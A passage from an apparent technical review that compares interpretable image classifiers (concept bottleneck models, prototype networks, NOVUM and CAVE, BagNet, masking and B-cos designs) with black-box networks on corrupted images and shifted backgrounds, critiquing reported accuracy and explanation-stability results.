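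It is also unclear how much the readable concepts contribute to this lead. When Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained the models on a random tenth of the CUB concepts, the independent CBM's clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 33.6%, while coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss still reached 82.4%, about the same as the standard network. The annotated values of 31 attributes are evidently not enough to tell most of the 200 species apart, so coop-CBM's concept scores must have carried a good deal of other information about the species. They may carry less when the model is trained on all the concepts, since rounding the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 at test time then reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou take this as a sign that the model does not depend on this leakage, but they did not repeat the check on corrupted images.

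The comparison also doesn't control for the extra labels used to train coop-CBM, which cover 312 attributes per bird. Koh and colleagues had already trained an ordinary network, with no bottleneck, to predict the concepts as a side task, and its error on clean CUB images fell from 17.5% to 16.2%. Concept annotations can therefore improve a black-box classifier too. Testing such a network on the corrupted images would show whether coop-CBM's advantage comes from its bottleneck or from the extra labels.

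The concept embedding model may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 in every model, whereas the original version used 5, and they acknowledge that this might skew the results.

### Models that get their concepts from CLIP

In an appendix, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also tested post-hoc CBMs and label-free CBMs, whose concept annotations come from CLIP. They consider the comparison unfair because CLIP's training data may bias the concepts and because the concept lists differ. They do not specify the backbones.

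| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3 | 63.3 | 19.0 | 76.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 78.4 | 62.7 | 15.7 | 80.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual path | 80.9 | 62.9 | 18.0 | 77.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 81.0 | 63.9 | 17.1 | 78.9 |

The label-free CBM was less accurate than the standard network on clean photographs but 0.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It is the only CBM in the study whose ranking against the standard network clearly reversed, but the 0.6-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

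The post-hoc CBM's residual path, which carries raw features past the concepts, added 2.5 points of accuracy on clean images but only 0.2 on corrupted ones. This fits the argument that information outside the concepts is fragile, although the path did not make the model less accurate on corrupted images.

Newer backbones are much more robust than Inception-v3, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison on them. Later studies have run similar but not equivalent tests. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) tested post-hoc and label-free CBMs on CIFAR-10-C as baselines for a region-based design, but results on 32 × 32 images are weak evidence about full-size photographs. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares two concept-based designs on CIFAR-100-C and measures how stable their concepts are under corruption. *Interpretable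 but Fragile?* (2026) compares a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM on the same backbone, but tests them with geometric and semantic changes to generated images.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared a CBM with a black-box classifier on the same vision-language backbone using corrupted full-size photographs. The best direct evidence is from 2023 and concerns networks that corruption damages severely, so it may not apply to more robust networks. The independent CBM's accuracy deficit shrank from 6.3 points on clean images to 1.0 on corrupted ones because the standard network lost 19 points, whereas a black-box classifier on DINOv3 loses only about four.

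### When the background changes and the bird does not

CBMs have a much clearer advantage on TravelingBirds, a dataset Koh and colleagues made by reshuffling the backgrounds of CUB bird images. The table gives error rates in percent. Its two rows come from separately trained models, so the difference between them does not measure a drop in accuracy.

| Test | Standard | Independent CBM | Sequential CBM | Joint CBM |
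|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUB photographs | 17.5 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 19.9 |
| TravelingBirds | 62.7 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 48.2 |

The standard network was the most accurate of the four models on ordinary photographs, but its error rate on TravelingBirds was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the CBMs'. Results varied by at most about 2 points between training runs.

The CBMs still misidentified nearly half of the birds. This is not surprising, because all birds of a species share the same concept annotations and the same type of scene, so in training the scene predicts every concept as reliably as it predicts the species. The shortcut is harder to learn for a concept that many species share, because the model would have to link the concept to all of their scenes and no others, which makes the bird's own features, such as its wing, a simpler clue.

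Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran a similar test with coloured backgrounds. They cut the CUB birds out of their photos, assigned each species a random colour, and used that colour behind 80% of its training pictures. The same colour appeared behind 80% of the species' pictures in one test set and 30% in the other. The table compares accuracy on the 30% set with the accuracy they reported on corrupted images, both in percent.

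| Model | Changed backgrounds | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 27.7 | 63.3 |
| Independent CBM | 30.9 | 62.3 |
| Sequential CBM | 30.8 | 61.8 |
| Joint CBM | 32.9 | 63.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 33.4 | 62.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 33.8 | 63.9 |
| Concept embedding model | 34.0 | 63.6 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 36.2 | 64.9 |

Every concept-based model was 3 to 8.5 points more accurate than the standard network when the backgrounds changed. The smallest of these differences are within the reported variation of 2 to 3 points. When the images were corrupted, the concept-based models differed from the standard network by less than 2 points in either direction.

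When a bird appears against a misleading background, the picture still contains everything needed to identify it. A standard network fails because it learned to rely on the background, and concept training can help because it influences which clues the network learns. Fog at test time is unlike any clue from training, and it hides some of the detail of the wing and beak, which a concept bottleneck cannot recover. A model's robustness to new backgrounds is therefore poor evidence that it is robust to fog.

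The advantage also does not hold for every background-like shortcut. In a third experiment, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained models to classify portraits as male or female on data in which blonde hair was correlated with being female, then tested them on pictures with more blonde men. The independent and sequential CBMs scored 76.2% and 76.1%, about the same as the standard network's 76.3%, while the joint CBM reached 80.1%. This fits Koh and colleagues' warning that robustness depends on the concepts and the shift. If hair colour is one of the concepts, for example, a CBM can still use it as a shortcut.

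Classifiers can also resist misleading backgrounds without readable concepts. On Waterbirds, a related dataset that sorts birds into land and water species, Eisenberg and colleagues raised the best CBM accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 65.1% to 72.0%. They acknowledge that black-box networks trained specifically to do well on the worst-performing group can be more accurate.

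### Errors inserted directly into the concepts

Some researchers corrupt the concept scores instead of the image, which tests the last layer of a CBM separately from the backbone. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, say this simulates what happens when an image is unclear or training data are scarce.

They compared two last layers on the same predicted concepts. One was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each class. The other was their own design, which stores an ideal list of zeros and ones for each class and picks the class with the smallest distance

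d(ĉ, p) = |ĉ₁ − p₁| + … + |ĉ_K − p_K|

where ĉ is the vector of K predicted concept scores and p is the stored list. They chose between 0% and 50% of each image's concepts at random and moved every chosen score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. A score of 0.9 for "grey wing" might become 0.2. They repeated this 100 times for each dataset.

Without noise, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the distance-based layer on all three datasets: 76.5% against 76.0% on CUB, 66.3% against 64.8% on skin lesions, and 99.2% against 99.0% on everyday objects. With noise, both lost accuracy, but the distance-based layer was consistently more accurate, especially at moderate to high noise levels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that logistic regression loses more accuracy because an error in a heavily weighted concept can dominate the sum.

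A small example shows why the distance is more tolerant of wrong concepts. Suppose the stored lists for two species of gull differ in ten of CUB's 312 concepts, and all scores are exactly 0 or 1. An error in any of the other 302 adds the same amount to both distances, so it doesn't change which species is closer. The classifier picks the right species of the two if at most four of the ten concepts are wrong, which happens about 85% of the time when 30% of concepts are flipped at random. In logistic regression, one wrong concept with a large weight could outweigh several correct ones.

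In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct wrong concept scores before the last layer uses them. Their model estimates how uncertain each score is and learns which concepts tend to occur together, imply one another or exclude one another. The more certain scores then help to revise the less certain ones. For instance, confident scores for "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" could raise a doubtful score for "grey wing".

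ReCBM was tested on CUB, white blood cells and an artificial dataset. One test replaced a growing share of the concepts with a neutral 0.5, and another flipped them to the opposite of the predicted value. Averaged over the three datasets and all shares from 0% to 100%, label accuracy with concepts set to 0.5 was 73.7% for ReCBM and 70.5% for a joint concept bottleneck model (CBM). With flipped concepts, it was 57.6% for ReCBM, 28.6% for the joint CBM and 36.1% for the best of the five baselines.

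ReCBM's large lead on flipped concepts depends on information a model wouldn't usually have, namely which concepts are wrong. Sui and colleagues marked every altered concept by setting its uncertainty to the maximum. When they switched off the parts of the model that use the uncertainty, accuracy on blood cells with half the concepts flipped fell from 76.0% to 14.7%. They also trained ReCBM on concepts altered and marked in this way, which is much like training on a benchmark's own corruptions.

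A foggy photograph doesn't come with such a list. The model's uncertainty might partly replace it, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept predictions became much less certain on noisy bird photographs. But fog would probably make many concepts uncertain at once, and ReCBM's advantage shrank as fewer reliable concepts remained.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou instead added Gaussian noise to the CUB concept values, with a different strength for each of ten groups of 20 species, so that the noise level became a clue to the species. Compared with ordinary clean accuracy, the independent CBM fell 6 points to 69.7%, and coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss fell 11 points to 72.7%. Again, the model with lower clean accuracy lost less but was still less accurate on the corrupted data.

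Such experiments are useful for choosing between last layers because they show how many wrong concepts each one can tolerate when the errors are scattered at random. They don't show how many concepts a backbone gets wrong at a given severity of fog, or which ones. Random flips affect the colour of the breast as often as the shape of the beak, while blur might erase the beak and leave the colour. The concepts that Zhang and colleagues left alone also kept their original confident scores, while a real corruption would probably weaken most of them. A black-box classifier has no concept scores to corrupt, so these tests cannot compare it with a CBM.

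One could connect the two kinds of experiment by running corrupted photographs through the backbone, counting the wrongly predicted concepts, and then flipping the same number of concepts at random in the predictions for clean photographs. If the real errors caused more misidentified birds than the random ones, tests with random flips would overestimate accuracy on corrupted photographs.

### Correcting the concepts by hand

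A person can also put correct values into the bottleneck, which is impossible with a black-box classifier. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that a CBM should, after someone corrects a set of concepts, be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from those concepts alone, even on unfamiliar images. Plain CBMs come close to this standard on noisy photographs because each correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed value. Concept embedding models fall short because of leakage.

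This could make a plain CBM more useful than a black-box classifier on bad images, provided that the person can still see the concepts. In thick fog, a birdwatcher may not be able to judge the beak any better than the model can. Koh and colleagues allowed corrections only for parts of the bird visible in the photograph. They still called their results optimistic, because the simulated expert never made mistakes and all birds of a species had the same concept values.

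## Do part-based and region-based classifiers keep their accuracy?

The evidence on part-based and region-based classifiers is patchier than that on CBMs, and little of it concerns the usual image corruptions. In a study of kidney stones, prototype networks did better than black-box networks on altered images with two backbones and worse with a third. A classifier that matches image features to a 3D model of each object handled corruption far better than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it did so even before researchers added a short list of readable concepts.

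### Kidney stones in altered colours

Urologists identify the type of a kidney stone partly by its colour, texture and shape. In *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNets to sort endoscope pictures into six types. They cut 12,000 square patches from 409 pictures and kept 400 patches per type for testing. They tried three backbones with 1, 3 or 10 prototypes per type, and compared the ProtoPNets with ordinary classifiers on the same backbones. Then they altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, shape and texture of the test patches.

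The table gives accuracy in percent. The ProtoPNet columns average the three numbers of prototypes, which made little difference.

| Backbone | Black box, clean | ProtoPNet, clean | Black box, altered | ProtoPNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 86.8 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| VGG16 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| Average | 84.8 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 56.9 |

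ProtoPNets lead by 2.9 points on altered patches, close to the 2.8 in the paper's abstract (the main text gives 1.9). The whole lead comes from ResNet-50, and without that backbone the ProtoPNets would trail by 1.9 points. With VGG16, all three ProtoPNets scored 4 to 7 points below the black-box network, although Flores-Araiza and colleagues write that their models "consistently perform better" on altered images.

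The black-box ResNet-50 may have trained badly. It was less accurate than its ProtoPNet counterparts even on clean patches, and its clean accuracy varied more than that of any other model. The DenseNet201 result is more interesting because the black-box network was 3.4 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on clean patches but 2.1 points less accurate on altered ones. The ranking reversed, but the change is small for a test set whose patches come from so few pictures. The ProtoPNets' clean scores are also slightly inflated, since the team kept whichever version did best on the test patches.

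Changes in hue hurt the ProtoPNets most on average, while moderate changes in brightness and saturation did little harm. The standard hue change was at most a tenth of the way round the colour wheel. Training had included flips, rotations and other geometric changes but no colour changes, so the networks weren't trained to ignore hue. It isn't obvious that they should ignore it, because if a specialist uses colour to tell two types apart, a large enough shift in hue could make one type look like the other, and the original label would then be wrong.

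These results support the phrase "competitively robust" in the paper's full title, but not the stronger claim "more robust". The six alterations also leave out noise, fog and compression.

### A 3D model of each category

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, built a classifier that stores a rough 3D model of every category. The model of a car, for instance, is a box with roughly 1,100 points on its surface. Each point is a small 3D Gaussian (a fuzzy blob) with its own feature vector. During training, the system is given the category of the object in each photograph and the direction it faces, so it can work out where each point would appear in the picture. Training then pulls the backbone's features at that place towards the point's vector and pushes them away from the vectors of distant points on the same object, of other categories and of the background. The left headlight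 of every car should end up with much the same features, and these should differ from those of a car door, a bus or the road.

To classify a new picture, NOVUM computes a score for each category y:

S(y) = Σᵢ max( maxₖ fᵢ · cₖ, maxₙ fᵢ · bₙ )

Here fᵢ is the feature vector at position i in the image, the cₖ are the point vectors of category y, and the bₙ are stored background vectors that all categories share. All vectors have length 1, so each dot product measures how closely two vectors align. Suppose a leaf covers part of a car, and the feature vector at a covered position matches a background vector better than any category's point vectors. That position then adds the same amount to every category's score, so it doesn't affect the answer.

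The sum ignores where the matches lie. A picture with a car's wheels above its roof would get the same score as an ordinary car if the local features were the same. The 3D box therefore influences what the backbone learns, but at test time the classifier counts matching parts much as BagNet does, though its features can draw on a larger area.

Jesslen and colleagues tested NOVUM on twelve corruptions of Pascal3D+, a set of photos of twelve kinds of object, such as buses, chairs and bottles. NOVUM's average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.6% for a mid-sized vision transformer and 78.7% for ResNet-50. NOVUM made less than half as many errors as ResNet-50, even though it also uses a ResNet-50 to extract features. The test did not include noise.

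### CAVE

A decision that depends on over a thousand points per category is hard to follow. In *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*, Pham, Jesslen and colleagues (2026) therefore group points with similar features into 20 clusters per category and keep only the average vector of each cluster. They call these averages concepts and the classifier CAVE. Each place in the picture now matches one of a category's 20 concepts, such as one for the front of a motorbike. The concepts are not named in advance, so a user learns what each one stands for from heat maps, which trace the score back to the pixels while keeping its total constant from layer to layer.

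CAVE also replaces the box with an ellipsoid. It can learn from directions estimated by another network, Orient-Anything, so nobody has to annotate them.

Pham and colleagues compared CAVE with a label-free CBM, ProtoPNet and three later prototype networks (TesNet, PIP-Net and MGProto), all with a ResNet-50 backbone. ImageNet3D is larger than Pascal3D+. The occluded test hides 20% to 80% of the Pascal3D+ pictures, and OOD-CV contains real photographs with an unusual pose, shape, setting, texture or weather. The table gives accuracy in percent.

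| Model | Pascal3D+ | ImageNet3D | Occluded | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 98.4 | 83.3 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 97.4 | 74.0 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| TesNet | 97.6 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 70.1 |
| PIP-Net | 95.7 | 51.0 | 68.6 | 60.0 |
| MGProto | 97.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| CAVE, estimated directions | 99.0 | 84.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| CAVE, annotated directions | 99.4 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
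| NOVUM, annotated directions | 99.5 | 88.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 |

CAVE was the most accurate of the interpretable models on every test. Under occlusion, MGProto was only 3 points behind, so CAVE's lead was smaller than the "around 10%" that the paper mentions. Accuracy on clean Pascal3D+ images was a poor predictor of accuracy under occlusion. PIP-Net was the least accurate model on clean images but did better than three of the others on occluded ones.

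CAVE's accuracy fell steeply as more of the picture was hidden, which the averages don't show. It was 94.8% with 20% to 40% of the picture hidden, 82.8% with 40% to 60% hidden, and 52.7% with more than 60% hidden. At this last level, it recognised 84% of sofas but only 21% of buses.

Most of these shifts are not image corruptions in the sense of ImageNet-C. The closest match is the weather part of OOD-CV, where CAVE's accuracy was 77.6%, ranging from 93% for bicycles to 30% for dining tables. These images are real photographs that differ from the training data in other ways too, so the weather may not account for the whole loss. The comparison with the other interpretable models pools all five kinds of shift, so CAVE's 7-point lead over the label-free CBM might be larger or smaller in fog alone.

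### Does the 3D model help, or do the concepts?

The last two rows of the table come close to isolating the effect of readable concepts, because NOVUM and CAVE both had annotated directions there. Replacing over a thousand points with 20 concepts changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on three of the four tests. On the fourth, OOD-CV, CAVE was 2.7 percentage points ahead. Part of that lead could come from the ellipsoid, which NOVUM doesn't have. NOVUM's score is also uncertain, because *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), an earlier version of the CAVE paper, reports 82.8% for NOVUM on OOD-CV, which would cut the lead to 1.2 percentage points.

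The quality of the 3D information mattered more. Training on estimated directions instead of annotated ones lowered CAVE's accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet3D, 4.5 under occlusion and 3.7 on OOD-CV. So the concepts seem to preserve whatever robustness NOVUM had but add little to it. They are still useful for anyone who wants explanations, since adding them barely reduced accuracy.

It is less certain that NOVUM's advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 comes from representing objects in three dimensions. NOVUM also has a finer feature map, explicit background vectors and a training method that compares features place by place, and its training used annotations that the ordinary network's did not. Any of these differences might help with fog or blur. One could test this by training NOVUM with its points on a flat outline of the object instead of a box. If that version kept most of the advantage,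 matching local parts would be the more likely explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether NOVUM counts as a black-box classifier. Jesslen and colleagues consider it more interpretable than standard models, because a user can colour each place in the picture by the point it matched. Pham and colleagues agree that its score breaks down exactly into those matches, but call it opaque because there are so many. If Jesslen and colleagues are right, comparing NOVUM with CAVE measures only the effect of a shorter explanation.

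### Measuring whether a concept stays on the same part

Pham and colleagues also wanted to know whether a concept refers to the same part of the object from one photograph to the next. Earlier measures rely on parts that people have outlined by hand, and a network may have learned a perfectly consistent part that nobody outlined. Their alternative, 3D consistency, uses a detailed computer model of the object, whose surface consists of small triangles. They scale a concept's heat map so that it sums to 1, project it onto the model, and add up the heat on each triangle. For two photographs with heat a_q and b_q on triangle q, they compute

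1 − ½ · Σ_q |a_q − b_q|

and average over all pairs of photographs of that category. If all the heat falls on the object, the result is the share that two photographs have in common. It is 1 when they highlight exactly the same triangles and 0 when they have none in common. (*Escaping Plato's Cave* uses a scale that runs the other way, so the two versions' scores are not interchangeable.)

| Model | Pascal3D+ | Occluded | OOD-CV |
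|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| NOVUM with concepts extracted afterwards | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TesNet | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

CAVE has the highest scores, but they fall by about 40% on the shifted images, a much larger percentage drop than in its accuracy. By contrast, ProtoPNet's consistency stays about the same under occlusion, while its accuracy falls from 97.4% to 60.5%.

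The measure favours CAVE somewhat, because CAVE learned from 3D directions and the measure is based on agreement in 3D. Viewpoint also limits the score, because photographs of a car from the left and right show different triangles. Even a concept that always marks the nearest wheel would therefore score well below 1.

A more serious problem is that the measure leaves out any concept that appears in fewer than half of a category's test images, so a concept that vanishes when an object is badly damaged or hidden doesn't lower the average. With 60% to 80% of the picture hidden, CAVE had no concepts left to score for aeroplanes, boats, buses and trains. Its published average fell only from 0.21 at the previous level of occlusion to 0.20, but the published values for the eight categories that still had a score fell from an average of 0.25 to 0.17.

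### Small patches, texture and shape

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet averages evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, so it can't detect the outline of a large object. Whether this makes it fragile depends partly on the role of texture in image classification, which researchers have long disputed.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a boat filled with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified them by shape, while ordinary networks trained on ImageNet tended to use texture. The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, which kept the shapes but made texture a poor guide to the category. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape and were also more robust to noise and blur. This suggested that relying on shape protects a network from corruption, which would imply that BagNet is vulnerable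 to it.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tested that conclusion by increasing reliance on shape in a different way. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories, using edge maps (outlines that a program extracted from the photographs) and then a mixture of edge maps and photographs. Of 400 pictures with conflicting cues, the ordinary network classified 63 by shape, the one trained on repainted pictures 144, and the one trained on edge maps 155. Randomising the style of the photographs inside the network during training raised the last figure to 193.

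Networks trained on edges showed no consistent improvement in robustness to corruption, though they should have done best if shape were what mattered. Training on repainted pictures helped considerably. The best training set for corruption blended repainted edge maps with the original photographs, and it strongly reduced the networks' reliance on shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness, as a form of data augmentation, and that greater attention to shape is a by-product. The experiment is small, but it separates style variety from reliance on shape, which had always changed together, and I see no easy way to reconcile the original explanation with its results.

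Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the premise in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "texture" in the conflicting pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an unfair share of the picture. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

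In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was retained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, or cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as a beak. A ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without overall shape and only 28% without local shape. Without local shape, the same architecture with modern training retained 62%, and people retained 76%.

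The methods don't remove equal amounts of each cue, which weakens the comparison between cues. By the paper's measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling leaves about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose less accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling simply because more of the texture remained. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s doesn't have this problem, since both were tested on the same pictures, and it suggests that training strongly influences which cues a network needs.

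The tiles in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than BagNet's patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses much of its accuracy on images shuffled this way, although BagNet's accuracy shows that patches of about this size contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. The false edges between shuffled tiles may account for some of the loss, but the two networks probably also use different evidence. If so, findings about what ordinary networks rely on may be of little use for understanding BagNet.

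BagNet's design still suggests that blur and pixelation would hurt it most, because they erase detail inside every patch and BagNet can't use an object's overall shape instead. Averaging across patches limits the harm from hiding a few of them. If Mummadi and colleagues are right that the benefit of training on varied styles doesn't depend on using the whole shape, such training might help even a network that uses only patches. Training BagNet and a ResNet-50 the same way, then testing both on each group of corruptions in ImageNet-C, would check these predictions directly.

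### Masks and B-cos networks

Another way to make a decision readable is to restrict the classifier to some of its features. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) add small networks that produce a mask of zeros and ones for the feature maps at several depths. Multiplying the feature maps by the masks deletes features wherever a mask is zero, and the classifier combines what remains. The networks learn to produce the masks from the category labels alone. On the bird datasets with misleading backgrounds, the team also pushed the masks to keep just 25% or 35% of the area. The masks show a user which places could have contributed to the answer.

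The table shows accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt-tiny with and without AIM. The AIM column gives the range over four settings. The Waterbirds figures are for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. The percentage in the Waterbirds name is the share of training pictures in which the background matches the bird.

| Test | Plain network | With AIM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.1–90.7 |
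| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 71.0–77.4 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | 81.6 | 90.7–92.7 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | 39.6 | 73.6–78.1 |

AIM's gain on TravelingBirds is about as large as the one Koh and colleagues obtained with concepts, and AIM needs no concept annotations. Higher accuracy did not always come with better explanations. With one setting on Waterbirds 95%, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7% while the share of the heat map on the bird fell from 68% to 63%.

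As with the CBMs, these gains on new backgrounds may not carry over to fog or noise. A mask could help if the damage lies outside the object, for example when raindrops blur one corner of the picture. But the networks that produce the masks use the same backbone features that the corruption disturbs. If fog makes them mask out the beak at one depth, the classifier can recover it only from a mask at another depth that kept it.

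B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, use the whole picture. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in an ordinary network, but shrinks that sum when the inputs and the weights point in different directions. For any single picture, the entire network is then equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights exactly explain the score.

An exact explanation doesn't make the score stable, because fog changes both the pixels and the weights. The shrinking could even make a unit more sensitive. Suppose fog lowers the cosine between inputs and weights from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves their lengths unchanged. An ordinary unit keeps 67% of its response, while a B-cos unit that squares the cosine keeps 44%. The herring gull still comes first if the scores of all species shrink by the same proportion, but if fog affects the gull's distinguishing features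 most, its lead would shrink more in the B-cos network than in an ordinary one. Finding out which happens in practice would require testing the B-cos network on corrupted photographs against an ordinary network with the same architecture and training.

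## Do the explanations survive when the image is corrupted?

Mild corruption often changes an explanation. In 40 to 46% of cases in one test on bird photographs, noise changed the body parts that ProtoPNet's prototypes matched. Some other designs are much more stable. But stability alone is a poor goal, because an explanation that never changes may contain little information about the picture.

### What should stay the same?

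*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists twelve properties of a good explanation. One is correctness, or how faithfully the explanation describes the model. Another is continuity, which means that similar images should get similar explanations. Keeping explanations stable when images are corrupted is a form of continuity.

An explanation can be stable without being correct. A program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable, but a user would learn nothing about the model from it. A correct explanation sometimes has to change. If a CBM detects a gull's "hooked beak" from the beak itself, the score for that concept should fall when fog hides the beak. If the score stays high, the model may be inferring the beak from the wing or the background, and Raman and colleagues found that irrelevant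 regions affect many concept scores. The CUB annotations encourage such guesses because they count a gull as hook-beaked even when its head is turned away. A concept score that doesn't change can therefore describe the bird correctly but mislead a user about what the model found in the picture.

Nauta and Seifert consider the decision process of part-prototype networks correct by design, since the displayed similarities are the numbers that produce the label. They make an exception for the image patch that the user sees. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the peak, which assumes that each cell describes the patch directly beneath it. One can test this assumption by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how fast the similarity falls. In tests that Nauta and Seifert review, the enlarged map was less accurate than Prototypical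 Relevance Propagation, a newer method that traces the similarity back through the network. The similarity fell faster when the deleted pixels were those highlighted by the newer method.

Corrupting an image can test whether an explanation is correct. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, add faint noise to everything outside the highlighted box. If the box contains everything the prototype responded to, the prototype's similarity score should barely change.

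Nauta and Seifert expect explanations to stay similar only when the model gives the original and corrupted images the same label, since a different label needs a different explanation. Averaging over both cases can mislead. Suppose two classifiers each score 0.8 for explanation stability when the prediction holds and 0.3 when it flips. If corruption leaves 80% of the first classifier's predictions and 50% of the second's unchanged, their average stability is 0.70 and 0.55. The second classifier's explanations look less stable, but only because its predictions flip more often.

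Comparing heat maps also requires choosing which class to map. Grad-CAM can produce a map for "herring gull" even when the network's answer has changed to "common gull". Comparing the herring gull maps of the clean and foggy pictures shows whether the evidence for that species has moved. If each map were instead drawn for the network's top answer, the maps could also differ because the answer changed.

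### Concept lists under corruption

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a post-hoc CBM called HypCBM and measures the stability of its concepts on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. The design accounts for some concepts implying others, as "dog" implies "animal". Hyperbolic space suits such a hierarchy because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree does with depth. HypCBM uses a frozen backbone that places general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

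Each concept has a cone, which is wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. If an image lies at angle φ from the axis of a cone with half-width ω, the concept's activation is

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where η sets how strict the test is. On CIFAR-100 it is 1.4. With a half-width of 40°, an image at 30° from the axis has an activation of 0.65, and one at 56° or more has an activation of zero. The last layer then predicts the label from the activations, so concepts at zero contribute nothing. Fog can move an image some distance inside a cone without removing the concept from the list.

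The paper measures stability by the Jaccard overlap between S, the set of concepts active on the clean image, and S′, the set active on its corrupted copy:

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

J is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either set. If 20 concepts are active before the corruption and 20 after it, and 10 are in both sets, the two sets contain 30 different concepts and J is 10/30, or 0.33. A value of 0.7 requires about 16 shared concepts out of 20.

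The baseline, a label-free CBM, had an overlap as low as 0.3 on noise at severity 1, or about 9 shared concepts out of 20. HypCBM's overlap was about 0.3 higher on average at this severity. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, it stayed above 0.7 even at severity 5, and its lead over the baseline was about 0.35 throughout. The baseline's average at severity 5 must therefore have been about 0.4, which is a fairer comparison with HypCBM's 0.7 than the 0.3 for mild noise.

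The lead is large, but the paper's definition of an active concept favours HypCBM. A label-free CBM gives almost every concept some score, so the paper applied a threshold that made the average number of active concepts equal in the two models. A concept whose score slips from just above the threshold to just below it then counts as lost, although the change would hardly affect the output of the label-free CBM's last layer. In HypCBM, an inactive concept does drop out of the calculation. Forced sparsity can also hurt the baseline's accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 images with a budget of five concepts, keeping only the highest scores lowered its accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%, though with a budget of 20 the loss was only 0.3 points.

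Some overlap would also occur between unrelated pictures. If a model activated a random half of its concepts on every picture, the expected overlap would be about 0.33. If it activated a random 20 of the 613 concepts used here, the expected overlap would be below 0.02. The threshold gives both models the same average number of active concepts, but it does not adjust for concepts active on almost every picture. HypCBM's wide cones for general concepts could produce many such concepts, even though the paper removes the most general fifth of the list. Measuring the overlap between clean pictures of different categories would show how much of the 0.7 is specific to the picture.

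The results also combine predictions that held with predictions that changed. The paper describes severity 3 as the tipping point for accuracy, so by severity 5 many predictions had probably changed while most of the concepts stayed the same. If a leopard is misclassified as a tiger, the explanation might keep "fur", "animal" and "four legs" and lose only "spots". The overlap would be high even though the concept that decided the answer was gone. Weighting each concept by its contribution to the predicted label would better measure what a user needs to know.

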